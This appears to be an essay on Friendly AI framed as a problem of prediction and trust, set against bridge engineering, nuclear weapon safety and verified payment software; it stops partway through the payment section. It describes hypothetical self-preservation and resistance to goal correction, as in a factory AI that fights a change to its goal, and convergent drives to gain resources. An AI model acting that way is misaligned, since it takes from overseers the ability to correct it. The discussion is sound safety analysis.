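# Friendly AI as a problem of prediction and trust: autonomous systems compared with engineered tools

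## What Friendly AI is, and four grounds for trusting a machine

Friendly AI is the project of building highly capable artificial intelligence whose effects on people are reliably good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, coined the term in 2000. People can justifiably rely on most engineered things, such as footbridges and lifts, before they are used because their designers can predict what they will do. That trust is harder to justify for a machine that picks its own actions, because nobody can fully predict what it will do. The case for treating Friendly AI as a separate problem rests on this difference.

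### The name, and the later word "alignment"

The phrase goes back at least to 25 October 2000, when Yudkowsky (2000) was answering posts in a mailing-list thread about "friendly AI" research. In another post, on 6 November, he wrote that he was drafting a section called "Friendly AI" for a longer paper, and admitted that he had once been cavalier about the issue, mostly because he had assumed by default that morality was objective. A first version of the section went out for comment in April 2001. In his announcement, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), Yudkowsky gave its size as 740 kilobytes, compared with 360 for the rest of the paper. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), launched it as a separate work that June.

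*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns outward behaviour and does not prescribe any inner mechanism, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. It covers every system capable of such planning, however advanced, so Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false.

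He also required that a Friendly AI not need explicit instructions for every possible situation, which matters more here than the definition. He imagines a planet where two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller there directs cars to whichever side produces fewer accidents, and its programmers need not know which side that is. Even completely successful designers would therefore be unable to write down the machine's actions in advance.

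In 2014 "alignment" began to replace "Friendly AI". Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. MIRI announced the agenda on 23 December in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). It is unclear who proposed the word. One contributor to the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined* recalled that the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested it to MIRI that year, and noted that MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. Another contributor asked Russell in person, and he said he had not coined the name. A chronology in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* begins with the phrase "value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay by Russell, and shows "alignment" becoming popular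 only in 2018.

"Friendly AI" and "alignment" overlap but differ in meaning. Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI by what the system does, and Soares and Fallenstein defined alignment by what it pursues. A machine could behave well for years while pursuing something its owners would hate, or have excellent goals and still blunder. Some later usage is narrower still. Under one definition that circulated in the discussion *Don't call it AI alignment*, alignment means getting a system to produce the outcomes its creators want, and methods for restricting the system count as "control". Creators can want bad outcomes, so a system could be aligned in this sense without being Friendly.

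### Tools, autonomous systems and goals

A tool, such as a toaster, carries out a function its designer specified and does not choose its own means to an end. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, points out that a toaster will burn bread as readily as brown it because nothing inside it represents the purpose of making toast. An autonomous system selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one, as an aircraft autopilot does when it moves the control surfaces to hold a heading. A goal-directed system chooses actions by their expected effect on an outcome that people built or trained it to bring about. A software agent asked to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon is goal-directed if it compares the expected results of each possible search or booking.

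These categories blend into one another. A thermostat, for example, is autonomous in a minimal sense because it switches the heating on without asking anyone. Yudkowsky describes two versions of the program inside it. In the cruder one, the heat comes on at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74, and the desired temperature, 73, may appear nowhere in the code. The other version stores 73 as a target that a programmer can look up and change, but it still contains no description of how heating or cooling gets a room to that temperature. An autopilot has more targets and corrects for more disturbances, but engineers have still fixed the means. A software agent stores the outcome and works out the means as it goes. The language-model agents of 2025 and 2026 are at this far end of the scale. They are trained language models with a browser or a command line, and they act over many steps.

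Systems along the scale differ in who supplies the means. In Yudkowsky's account of a goal system, a supergoal is a state of the world, A, that is desirable in itself. If the system predicts that B leads to A, B becomes desirable too, for as long as that prediction holds, and whatever leads to B usually becomes desirable in turn. The designer supplies A, but the system arrives at B and whatever leads to it through its own predictions, and the designer may never have thought of them.

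Soares and Fallenstein recount a small real case of this, a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. They used a genetic algorithm (a program that varies designs at random and keeps those that score well) to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. This solution would not have been possible on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. The result was harmless, but it shows that a search for ways to reach a goal can find one the designer had not considered, even when the search involves no planning.

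The worry grows as systems gain foresight. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues as a means to a further end, and it is convergent if it would help with many different final goals. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, predict that advanced AIs will seek to preserve themselves, acquire resources and improve themselves, since these help with almost any final goal. Omohundro (2008) likewise held that such behaviour would arise from the nature of goal-driven systems, without anyone programming it in. *What is Friendly AI?* gives the clearest example, in which an AI in a car factory has the absolute goal of painting cars green and the factory decides it wants red. If the AI can foresee that changing its goal would mean fewer green cars, the change is undesirable by its present goal, and it will resist. The article proposes building the AI to treat its goals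 as probable readings of what people want, open to correction. Its guess is that this would take little effort compared with building a working goal system at all. These arguments were about machines that did not yet exist, and how well they apply to an actual machine depends on how far it chooses by predicted consequences, which somebody has to find out for each machine.

### Predictable and harmless are different things

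A machine can be predictable without being safe, though people often use "predictable" to mean "safe". The maker of a time bomb knows what it will do and at what minute. Its effects are harder to predict because they depend on who is nearby. Whether those effects are acceptable is a separate question, and technical knowledge of the bomb doesn't settle it.

People can also predict a technology's behaviour well but its effects very poorly. The engineers who filled refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons knew exactly how the compressor would run, but for decades nobody knew that the gas would damage the ozone layer. *Dreams of Friendliness* argues that human minds are not powerful enough to foresee all the effects of the most powerful technologies they can create. People tend to decide late whether a technology is acceptable. Muehlhauser and Bostrom quote J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory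 that designed the atomic bomb, as saying that people go ahead with something "technically sweet" and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success.

People also commonly trust machines whose actions they can't predict in detail, though this is less often noticed. Nobody can predict the exact path a robot vacuum cleaner will take across a living room, but people accept this because it can do little worse than knock over a plant. Being unable to list a machine's actions in advance is a reason to object to it only when the machine can also do a great deal of damage.

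### The system built right, and the right system

Engineers handle the gap between how a system behaves and what is acceptable by writing a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Verification shows that the system meets its specification, and validation shows that the specification is what people need. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) express verification as the question "Did I build the system right?" and validation, which they call validity, as "Did I build the right system?"

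They also explain that a successful verification proves a theorem of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A correctly verified machine can therefore still fail us in two ways. The first is that φ is false. A thermostat with flawless code will overheat a house if its sensor hangs beside a draughty door, because the proof depends on the sensor reading the temperature of the room. The second is that ψ is a bad requirement. Their example, from Russell and Norvig's textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It will meet this requirement by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again, so the requirement should have been a clean floor.

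No further proof can close this second gap because, as Russell and colleagues note, "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check the specification against. They add that programmers commonly find it harder to write correct specifications than correct code. If a vacuum cleaner's specification is wrong, the owner notices within the hour and somebody corrects it. Friendly AI is hard partly because there may not be time to notice and correct such a mistake in a sufficiently capable system.

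### Four grounds for trust

People have relied on machines for broadly four kinds of reason.

The oldest ground for trust is calculation with a margin. An engineer calculates the loads a structure will meet, then makes it stronger than those loads require, to cover errors in the calculation and flaws in the steel. The trust holds only inside the operating envelope, the range of conditions that the calculations and tests covered.

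Developers can prove that some software meets its specification. The makers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved mathematically that it meets a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Such proofs assume a fixed and known computer, but according to Russell and colleagues, a robot works in surroundings that its designer knows at best partially.

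One ground for trusting a machine is a long record, meaning that it has run for many years or many miles and somebody has counted the failures. This requires no theory of the machine. Statistical learning theory can turn such samples into guarantees ("with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is below ε"), but mostly under the somewhat unrealistic condition that the cases are independent and all come from the same source. Even under that condition, Russell and colleagues judge the number of samples needed for a meaningful guarantee to be prohibitively large. Soares and Fallenstein argue that even extensive testing is not enough for a smarter-than-human system, because it may find plans that no tester had imagined.

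The remaining ground for trust is knowledge of what the system aims at, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, think will be needed for a general intelligence. Vinge's principle, named for the novelist Vernor Vinge, holds that in a domain too complex for perfect play, a less capable agent cannot predict the exact actions of a more capable one, but may still predict what those actions tend toward. Knowledge of the system's aims is meant to support trust even then. Yudkowsky's 2001 design would have stored its goals as explicit content that programmers could inspect and correct. It is far from obvious that anyone can read a trained neural network's aims in the same way.

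Engineers seldom rely on just one of these grounds. In industries such as nuclear power, they combine them in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A regulator can agree with every calculation in it and still refuse the licence, because engineers can't calculate how much risk is acceptable.

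## A bridge: known loads and a margin of safety

To predict whether a bridge will stand, an engineer compares its load with its resistance. The load is everything the bridge has to carry, such as its own weight, traffic and wind. The resistance is the load at which it would give way. The engineer knows neither exactly, because two beams from the same steelworks differ slightly in strength and nobody can say how heavy the worst traffic jam of the next 50 years will be. The engineer therefore describes each with a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how much the actual value typically differs from the mean.

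### The reliability index

Resistance minus load is the margin, and the bridge fails if the margin falls below zero. If resistance and load vary independently, the mean margin is the difference between their means, and its variance (the standard deviation squared) is the sum of their variances. The reliability index, β, counts how many standard deviations lie between the mean margin and zero:

β = (mean resistance − mean load) / √(variance of resistance + variance of load)

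If both quantities also follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the probability of failure is the share of the curve that lies more than β standard deviations below the mean.

If a beam has a mean resistance of 160 tonnes with a standard deviation of 12, and its load has a mean of 100 tonnes with a standard deviation of 10, the mean margin is 60 tonnes with a standard deviation of √(144 + 100), or about 15.6. Dividing the mean margin by its standard deviation gives a β of about 3.84, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 6 in 100,000. BSI's *EN 1990* (2002), the British edition of the European standard on the basis of structural design, recommends a minimum β of 3.8 for ordinary structures over 50 years, or about 7 in 100,000, so the beam just passes.

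Engineers rarely calculate β for every beam. They usually multiply the expected loads by factors above 1, divide the expected strengths by others, and check that the reduced strength still exceeds the increased load. This partial factor method remains the main one in the revised standard, according to UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990*. Committees choose the factors so that designs have a β close to the target.

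The reliability target depends partly on cost. *Target Reliability*, from the JCSS, an international committee on structural safety, recommends that engineers usually accept a lower target for an existing structure than for a new one, because strengthening something already built costs more.

A figure like 6 in 100,000 looks more precise than it is. It comes from the far tail of the bell curve, where there are hardly any measurements. It leaves out human error, which causes many real failures, and any loads that the engineers didn't include in the calculation. It is also very sensitive to the mean load on the beam. If that load rises from 100 tonnes to 120, β drops to 2.56 and the probability of failure rises to about 5 in 1,000, more than 80 times what it was.

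### London: walkers who responded to the bridge

The Millennium Bridge, a shallow suspension footbridge across the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. Penn State's *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues* estimates that more than 100,000 people gathered to cross it that day, with as many as 2,000 on the deck at once. The deck began to sway from side to side so strongly that people struggled to keep their balance. Limiting the number of people on it did not solve the problem, and the bridge closed on 12 June. Taylor Devices' *Damper Retrofit of the London Millennium Footbridge* (2019) puts the peak sideways acceleration at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration of a falling object.

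The designers of the London Millennium Bridge had considered the load from pedestrians. Armies have told soldiers to break step on bridges ever since marching troops brought down the Broughton Suspension Bridge in England in 1831, but that precaution is about vertical bouncing. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) explains that a walker's sideways push is only about a tenth of the downward force, and that engineers assumed the sideways pushes of a crowd walking out of step would more or less cancel. In effect, they assumed that the load didn't depend on how the bridge was moving.

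Arup, the engineering firm on the design team, tested that assumption with crowds. *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* describes how a constant number of people walked steadily over each span in turn, at a speed that matched one of the span's natural rhythms, while instruments recorded the deck's acceleration. Arup used these records to calculate how much sideways force the walkers fed back into the deck for a given sideways speed of the deck. The force acted in the direction in which the deck was already moving, so the walkers were cancelling the deck's damping, the friction-like loss that makes a sway die away.

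The first proposed cause was "synchronous lateral excitation", in which a slight sway leads some walkers to fall into step with the deck, their combined pushes increase the sway, and more walkers then fall into step. Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* gave this explanation while contractors were still installing the repair, and added that many other bridges would move the same way under a similar crowd. The bridge became a textbook example of synchronisation.

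Belykh and colleagues think this gets the order wrong, and that the sway causes any falling into step. They trace the idea to the physicist Brian Josephson, who wrote four days after the opening that the trouble came from people trying to keep their balance, as when several people stand up at once in a small boat. For example, when two walkers with exactly opposite gaits put a foot down at the same moment, their sideways pushes cancel. If the deck then shifts to the left, one walker's supporting leg leans further from the vertical and pushes harder sideways, while the other's becomes more upright and pushes less. The net push is now to the left, in the direction the deck is moving, even though neither walker has changed step.

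Let c₀ be the bridge's own damping and σ the average amount that each walker adds, which is usually negative. With N walkers the total damping is c₀ + Nσ, which reaches zero when N = −c₀/σ. A sway dies out if there are fewer walkers than this and grows exponentially if there are more. For the Millennium Bridge the critical number is about 165 people, according to ScienceAlert's *There's a fascinating new explanation*. Such a sudden threshold makes it hard to rely on experience, because a bridge that is steady with 150 people on it may give little warning of how it will move with 170.

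The observations favour the revised account. Belykh and colleagues found reports of about 30 bridges that had swayed under crowds, with little evidence that the walkers were in step; the most definitive study put the share of walkers in step at 20%. Instruments on the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol recorded two simultaneous sideways vibrations, neither matching the average walking pace, which is hard to explain with the older theory. However, many of the 30 reports are anecdotal, and the direct tests of the formula used computer models of walkers. The threshold also depends on how people place their feet, and laboratory treadmill tests have confirmed that a walker takes energy out of the sway at some combinations of frequencies.

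The repair worked whichever explanation was right. According to the University of Manchester's *Dynamics*, engineers added 37 viscous dampers, most of them under the deck. These resist movement much as a car's shock absorbers do, which raises the damping, c₀. In the formula, ten times the damping allows ten times the walkers. Taylor Devices, which made the dampers, reports tests with groups of up to 2,000 people, and Belykh and colleagues agree that added dampers cure the problem. Arup could size the repair without settling why people pushed as they did, because it had measured on the bridge itself how hard they pushed.

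Engineers could have found this out earlier. Belykh and colleagues list a 1972 report of a German footbridge that responded strongly to 300 to 400 people, and a 1993 report of a Japanese one. These cases had little influence on design before 2000.

### Baltimore: ships that outgrew the bridge

The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore had stood for 47 years when the *Dali*, a container ship 984 feet long, struck it on 26 March 2024. The ship had lost power and steering on its way out of the harbour, and it hit Pier 17, one of the two piers beside the shipping channel. Much of the bridge fell into the river, and six members of a road crew died.

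When the bridge opened in 1977, the national design rules didn't mention ship collisions, but its builders had protected it anyway. According to *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025), an interim report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the two main piers had crushable fenders of concrete and timber, and four round barriers called dolphins, each 28 feet across, stood in the water nearby. In 1980 a 390-foot container ship, the *Blue Nagoya*, lost its steering and hit Pier 17. The fender stopped the ship but was destroyed, and the pier's columns needed only minor repairs. The fender was rebuilt to the original design.

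The bridge passed a real test in that collision, but the *Blue Nagoya* weighed about a tenth as much as the *Dali*. Ships calling at Baltimore grew over the following decades, especially after the Panama Canal expansion of 2016, while the piers and the dolphins stayed the same. The *Dali* reached Pier 17 without touching any of the four dolphins. Inspectors had examined the bridge in 2021 and 2023 and rated it satisfactory, with the pier protection in place and working. They were checking whether the bridge had deteriorated, and it hadn't, but changes in river traffic had put it outside its operating envelope.

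A method for catching this had existed since 1991. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) published it after a decade of work that followed another fatal collision, at Tampa Bay in 1980. For each pier and each class of ship, the engineer multiplies five numbers:

- the number of such ships that pass in a year
- the probability that one goes off course
- the probability that a ship off course hits the pier
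- the probability that the hit brings the bridge down
- a factor for anything that shields the pier, such as an island or a dolphin

The sum of these results is the expected number of collapses per year. AASHTO accepts 0.0001, or one collapse in 10,000 years, for a bridge it classes as critical or essential. Nobody had done this calculation for the Key Bridge. AASHTO recommended the calculation for older bridges, but neither AASHTO nor the federal highway agency could require it.

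The NTSB did the calculation after the collapse, using recent ship traffic, and got 0.002921 collapses a year, or one in about 340 years. That is almost 30 times the accepted limit. A bridge exposed to that traffic for 50 years would have roughly a 14% chance of being brought down by a ship. Nearly all of the risk came from Piers 17 and 18, on either side of the channel.

A calculation made after a disaster deserves some suspicion, since the investigators knew what answer would look sensible. But the same method has given different answers for other bridges. Consultants for the Mackinac Bridge in Michigan got 0.000097, as reported in WXYZ's *Mackinac Bridge falls below threshold of collapse risk from vessel collision*. Their review called this "comfortably" below the threshold, though it was only 3% below. Maryland's Bay Bridges did not meet the threshold for new bridges, according to MDTA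 (2025), the state authority that also owned the Key Bridge. The NTSB had identified 68 bridges, including the Mackinac, that had no assessment based on recent traffic. It also cautioned that a bridge below the threshold can still collapse and that one above it may never collapse.

To use this method, engineers need to know roughly how often ships lose control, for any reason, and how heavy they are. They don't need to foresee the cause. No bridge engineer could have predicted how the *Dali* would lose power. NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) explains that a signal wire came loose because a label around it had kept it from going fully into its socket.

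CBS News' *Coast Guard warns bigger ships pose risks to aging bridges* reports that a US Coast Guard inquiry found in September 2026 that bridge protection had not kept pace with the size of ships. A ship striking a bridge was the most feared worst case at 8 of the 11 ports the inquiry evaluated. Replacing the Key Bridge will cost an estimated $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion, part of which pays for fenders larger than a football field.

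### Loads that do not look for the weak point

Both failures began with a false assumption about the surroundings. In London it was false on the first day, because the force of the walkers' steps depended on the bridge's sway. In Baltimore the protection was adequate for at least one ship in 1980 but became inadequate as ships grew. A larger margin would have helped in both places, but an engineer can choose its size only after identifying the load. Similarly, a formal proof that software meets its specification holds only while its assumptions about the surroundings are true.

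Engineers could repair the first bridge and diagnose the second because nobody was trying to damage either one. The walkers adapted to the first bridge, but in a simple and repeatable way, so Arup could measure the effect with volunteers and rely on the next crowd to behave much the same. The ships didn't adapt to the second bridge. A ship that loses power drifts with its momentum and the current, and usually misses. The AASHTO calculation depends on this, because two of its five numbers are the probability that a ship goes off course and the probability that it then hits a pier.

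Someone who set out to destroy the bridge would make both of those probabilities close to 1, and would aim for Pier 17 or 18. The bridge would be as strong as before, but the calculated frequency of collapse would no longer apply, because records of drifting ships contain no information about a saboteur's intentions. Engineers can treat steel and wind statistically because neither searches for the weakest joint in a structure. A goal-directed system searches for whatever action best serves its goal. If that action happens to lie where the designers' assumptions are weakest, the system may find it without any wish to cause harm, and the rarity of such actions in the past is poor evidence that it won't.

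## A nuclear weapon: one effect wanted, all others excluded

A nuclear weapon can kill far more people than a falling bridge, but it doesn't search for anything either. Its designers decide what it will do and on what signal. They have to predict whether it will go off and, separately, how large the effects will be if it does. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, despite dozens of crashes and fires, so even a very dangerous tool can behave much as its makers intend. It is harder to say how much of that record is due to the makers' predictions.

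### Always and never

American policymakers wanted nuclear weapons that would always work if called upon and never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers much of this safety, named its documentary *Always/Never* after that demand. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* states that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason.

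The two requirements conflict, because anything that blocks an accidental detonation is also one more part that has to work in a real attack. The Sandia engineer Jason Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, reports that the Army objected for this reason in the late 1950s, when Sandia wanted to add a safety switch to missile warheads. Suppose a switch wrongly lets the firing signal through in 1 accident in 1,000, and wrongly blocks it in 1 authorised use in 100. Three such switches in a row, failing independently, would all let the signal through in one accident in a billion, but they would also cause a dud in about 3 of every 100 authorised uses.

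### One in a million, one in a billion

In early American weapons, crews kept the nuclear material separate until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s, "sealed-pit" weapons, with the material already inside, began to replace them. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes the official reaction. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because four separate control mechanisms had to operate first. However, a 1959 Sandia study described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

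Nobody had agreed on the percentages. Weaver describes one military study that assumed the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major earthquakes. It recommended limiting the yearly probability of an accidental explosion to 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s some agencies were calculating the probability of a detonation once an accident had happened, while others included the probability of the accident itself. It was often unclear whether a figure referred to one weapon or all of them.

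In 1968 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, fixed the terms. The Department of Defense still applies essentially the same three limits:

- In normal conditions, before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the probability of a nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a plane crash, a lightning strike or a fire, it must not exceed 1 in a million per accident.
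- If the weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed 1 in a million. Engineers call this one-point safety.

For an arsenal of 10,000 weapons that each serve ten years, the limit for normal conditions allows about one accidental detonation in a million years. This limit is about 70,000 times stricter than the European target for an ordinary building or bridge over 50 years.

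### Why nobody can test for one in a million

To show by trials alone, with 95% confidence, that an unwanted effect happens less than once in a million accidents, engineers would need about three million accidents without it. Each would have to be a crash or fire involving a complete weapon, and the trials would still cover only the kinds of accident the engineers had thought to stage.

There have been far too few real accidents to help, since 30 without a detonation would show, at the same confidence, only that the probability of a detonation in an accident was below about 1 in 10. Weaver counts more than 30 accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960, but many involved older weapons with separate nuclear material, which provide little evidence about the sealed kind. Military spokesmen still took comfort from the record. Weaver answers with the physicist Richard Feynman's remark about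 the space shuttle *Challenger*, that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next.

In the late 1960s Sandia's engineers began burning and crushing components to see how the parts would behave. Circuit boards melted and formed new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers displayed the remains to visiting officials in a "burned board room", and within two years they had a new approach.

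The weapon's design puts the parts essential to detonation behind a barrier. The only way through is a switch that responds to one complicated signal. A person has to supply that signal, and a loose wire or a lightning strike is extremely unlikely to imitate it. At least one essential part must also fail permanently before the barrier does, just as a household fuse melts before the wiring can catch fire. Engineers then don't need to predict how hot a fire will be, as long as they know that any fire hot enough to breach the barrier will already have disabled the weapon. They can test this in a laboratory because it depends on which of two parts fails first.

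Designers reach the required figures by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate safety systems. Weaver considers it extremely difficult, and often impossible, to show that a single device is reliable to one in a million. But two independent systems that each fail once in a thousand accidents will both fail in only one accident in a million, and three will all fail in one in a billion. He cautions that this works only if the systems fail independently, which becomes harder to ensure as a design grows more complex. If 1 accident in 10,000 crushes both of two such systems, the combined probability of failure is at least 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the claimed figure, even though each system may pass its own tests.

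These methods spread slowly, and by 1990 only half of the American stockpile had the new features. A formal review in the mid-1970s could not work out how unsafe some existing weapons were. William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, later wrote a history of the subject, which the National Security Archive (2022) obtained and published. He thought the public should accept that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

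### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, seven years before Walske's criteria, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each fell from it. Both had their arming switches set to "safe".

Official reports call the bombs Weapon 1 and Weapon 2. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out Weapon 1's safety pins, which were on cords so that the crew could remove them from the cockpit. The bomb then fell much as it would have in an attack. Its parachute opened, the devices that respond to a fall operated, and the impact produced a firing signal, but the arming switch was still at "safe" and the bomb did not explode. Weapon 2's parachute did not open, and the bomb hit the ground before the sequence could finish. When a recovery team dug out its arming switch, the indicator pointed to "armed", but the impact had turned the indicator and broken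 the contacts.

The argument over how close the accident came to a nuclear explosion is about Weapon 1, since Weapon 2 was not close. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the accident in a 1969 document that became public in 2013. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), he counted four safety mechanisms in the bomb. One had no effect in the air and the aircraft's breakup defeated two more, which left "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch". The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, also thinks it was close. He quotes a Sandia film in which an engineer says switches of this kind had operated inadvertently in some 30 other incidents.

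Michael Maggelet, who has written a history of nuclear weapons accidents, asks in *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation* (2013) how close the bomb came to detonating and answers "Not at all." The crew had to complete at least 19 steps, from two separate positions in the aircraft, before they could arm and drop a weapon. He says that all three safety switches in Weapon 1 stayed safe. He adds that in the inadvertent incidents only the one switch moved, and no weapon ever became ready to fire.

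Most of the physical facts about Weapon 1 are agreed, and the dispute is largely over how to count barriers. The 19 steps describe how a crew would arm the bomb on purpose, and the crash bypassed some of the precautions that depended on the crew. At least one of the other switches ran on current that had to pass through the arming switch first, so it was not an independent barrier. Jones's count of one therefore seems closer to the truth, but it does not give the probability of an explosion. Nobody knows how likely the breakup was to send the right voltage down the right wire, so Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, went beyond the evidence when he said that only "the slightest margin of chance" had prevented an explosion.

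The accident did more damage to the 1958 argument that several separate mechanisms made the risk negligible. A bomb falling out of a disintegrating bomber moves much like one that has been dropped, so devices that responded to a fall responded the same way to both. The breakup of the aircraft caused several safeguards to fail together, and multiplying their separate failure rates would have given a meaningless answer. The later requirement for a signal that an accident is unlikely to produce addresses this weakness.

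It deals less well with people who intend harm. Walske's figures cover accidents and malfunctions but, like the collision figures for bridges, not sabotage. The United States relies on other precautions against sabotage, including guards, coded controls, background checks and a rule that nobody may be alone with a weapon. Stevens once noticed that the training manuals were detailed enough to teach a malicious reader how the weapons worked, and recommended giving the manuals to fewer people.

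### The atmosphere and Castle Bravo

Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the American bomb project had to consider whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere by starting a nuclear reaction that spread through the air. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the physicist Hans Bethe, who recalled in 1991, 46 years after the test, that Edward Teller had given the problem to Emil Konopinski, and that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". The written calculation, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946.

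A fire spreads only if the burning region gains energy faster than it loses it. In very hot air, colliding nitrogen nuclei would release energy, while radiation would carry energy away. The three physicists compared these rates, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses "always overcompensate the gains" whatever the temperature. They reached this result even though they deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts.

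They were worried that the ratio of energy losses to gains fell as the temperature rose, reaching a minimum of only about 1.6. But they argued that no bomb then under consideration could heat the air that much, and that a further kind of energy loss would stop the reaction even if one did. At the 1945 test, James Conant, a chemist who helped run the wartime research effort, saw a flash so much longer than he expected that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

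A later prediction failed. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got about 15. They had treated part of the fuel as inert, but it reacted and greatly increased the yield. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The forecast was wrong because the calculation left out a reaction, and a wider margin of the usual kind would not have corrected that. The designers could have measured every reaction on their list more precisely and still have expected about 6 megatons. The designers of the London footbridge made the same kind of omission.

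Able physicists made both predictions about conditions that no laboratory could reproduce, so nobody could have judged which to trust by the physicists' expertise. The form of the calculations was a better guide. The ignition calculation only had to show that energy losses would exceed gains. The physicists could exaggerate the gains, and any loss they had overlooked would have made the atmosphere safer still. The Bravo forecast had to give a figure for the yield, which would be right only if the list of reactions was complete, and an overlooked source of energy would make the explosion larger than planned.

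This was a reason to trust the ignition result more, though not completely. An unlisted reaction in the air would have added to the gains, and where the ratio was 1.6, a 60% increase in gains would have cancelled the margin. The reaction missing from the Bravo forecast raised the yield by about 150%. The physicists were safer than the ratio suggests because they also argued that their bombs could not heat the air to the dangerous temperature, and this argument didn't depend on having listed every reaction.

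After Bravo, the designers could measure the yield, find the reaction they had missed and correct the next forecast. But if the ignition calculation had been wrong, nobody would have survived to correct it, so the fact that it was right is weak evidence that calculations of this kind can be trusted.

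## Payment software: a written specification and a proof

A bank's software has to withstand thieves from its first day. Its programmers can't assume, as a bridge engineer can, that dangerous inputs will be rare, because thieves look for them. They also can't test every case. A program with only 12 operations has about 4 × 10²¹ possible sequences of 20 steps, even before counting different amounts and accounts. Programmers can still prove that certain things never happen in any of these sequences, but they need a precise specification and a fixed list of operations to do so.

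### The Mondex purse

Mondex was an electronic purse, a smartcard that held money. A team at National Westminster Bank, in the UK, began developing it in the early 1990s. *The certification of the Mondex electronic purse to ITSEC Level E6* (Woodcock, Stepney and colleagues, 2008) explains that one card could pay another directly, without the bank taking part. The bank had very little control over money after loading it onto a card, so a criminal who broke the card's security could in effect print money. The card had 256 bytes of working memory, and it lost power whenever somebody pulled it out of the reader, even halfway through a payment.

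Stepney, Cooper and Woodcock (2000), in *An Electronic Purse*, published a shortened version of the specification and its proof. Two of the security properties concern the total amount of money:

- **No value is created.** The sum of all the purses' balances never increases.
- **All value is accounted for.** The sum of all the balances, plus the total lost in failed transfers, never changes.

The two properties are B′ ≤ B and B′ + L′ = B + L, where B is the sum of the balances and L is the total lost before an operation, and B′ and L′ are the same quantities after it. A transfer may therefore lose money, as long as the system can account for the loss.

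Suppose that Anna has £10 on her card, Ben has £5, and Anna pays Ben £3. Once both cards have the details, the transfer takes three messages. Ben's purse requests £3. Anna's purse deducts £3 and sends a payment message. Ben's purse adds £3 and sends an acknowledgement. If a purse abandons the transfer while it is waiting for the payment or the acknowledgement, it records the details in a log. The result depends on which message goes missing:

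| Message that never arrives | Anna's balance | Ben's balance | Purses that log the transfer | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | £10 | £5 | Ben's | £0 |
| Payment | £7 | £5 | Both | £3 |
| Acknowledgement | £7 | £8 | Anna's | £0 |

The balances and the lost money add up to £15 in every row. Anna's purse can't distinguish a lost payment from a lost acknowledgement, because in both cases it deducts £3 and receives no reply. But the money is missing only if both purses have logged the transfer, so anyone who compares the logs can work out what Anna is owed.

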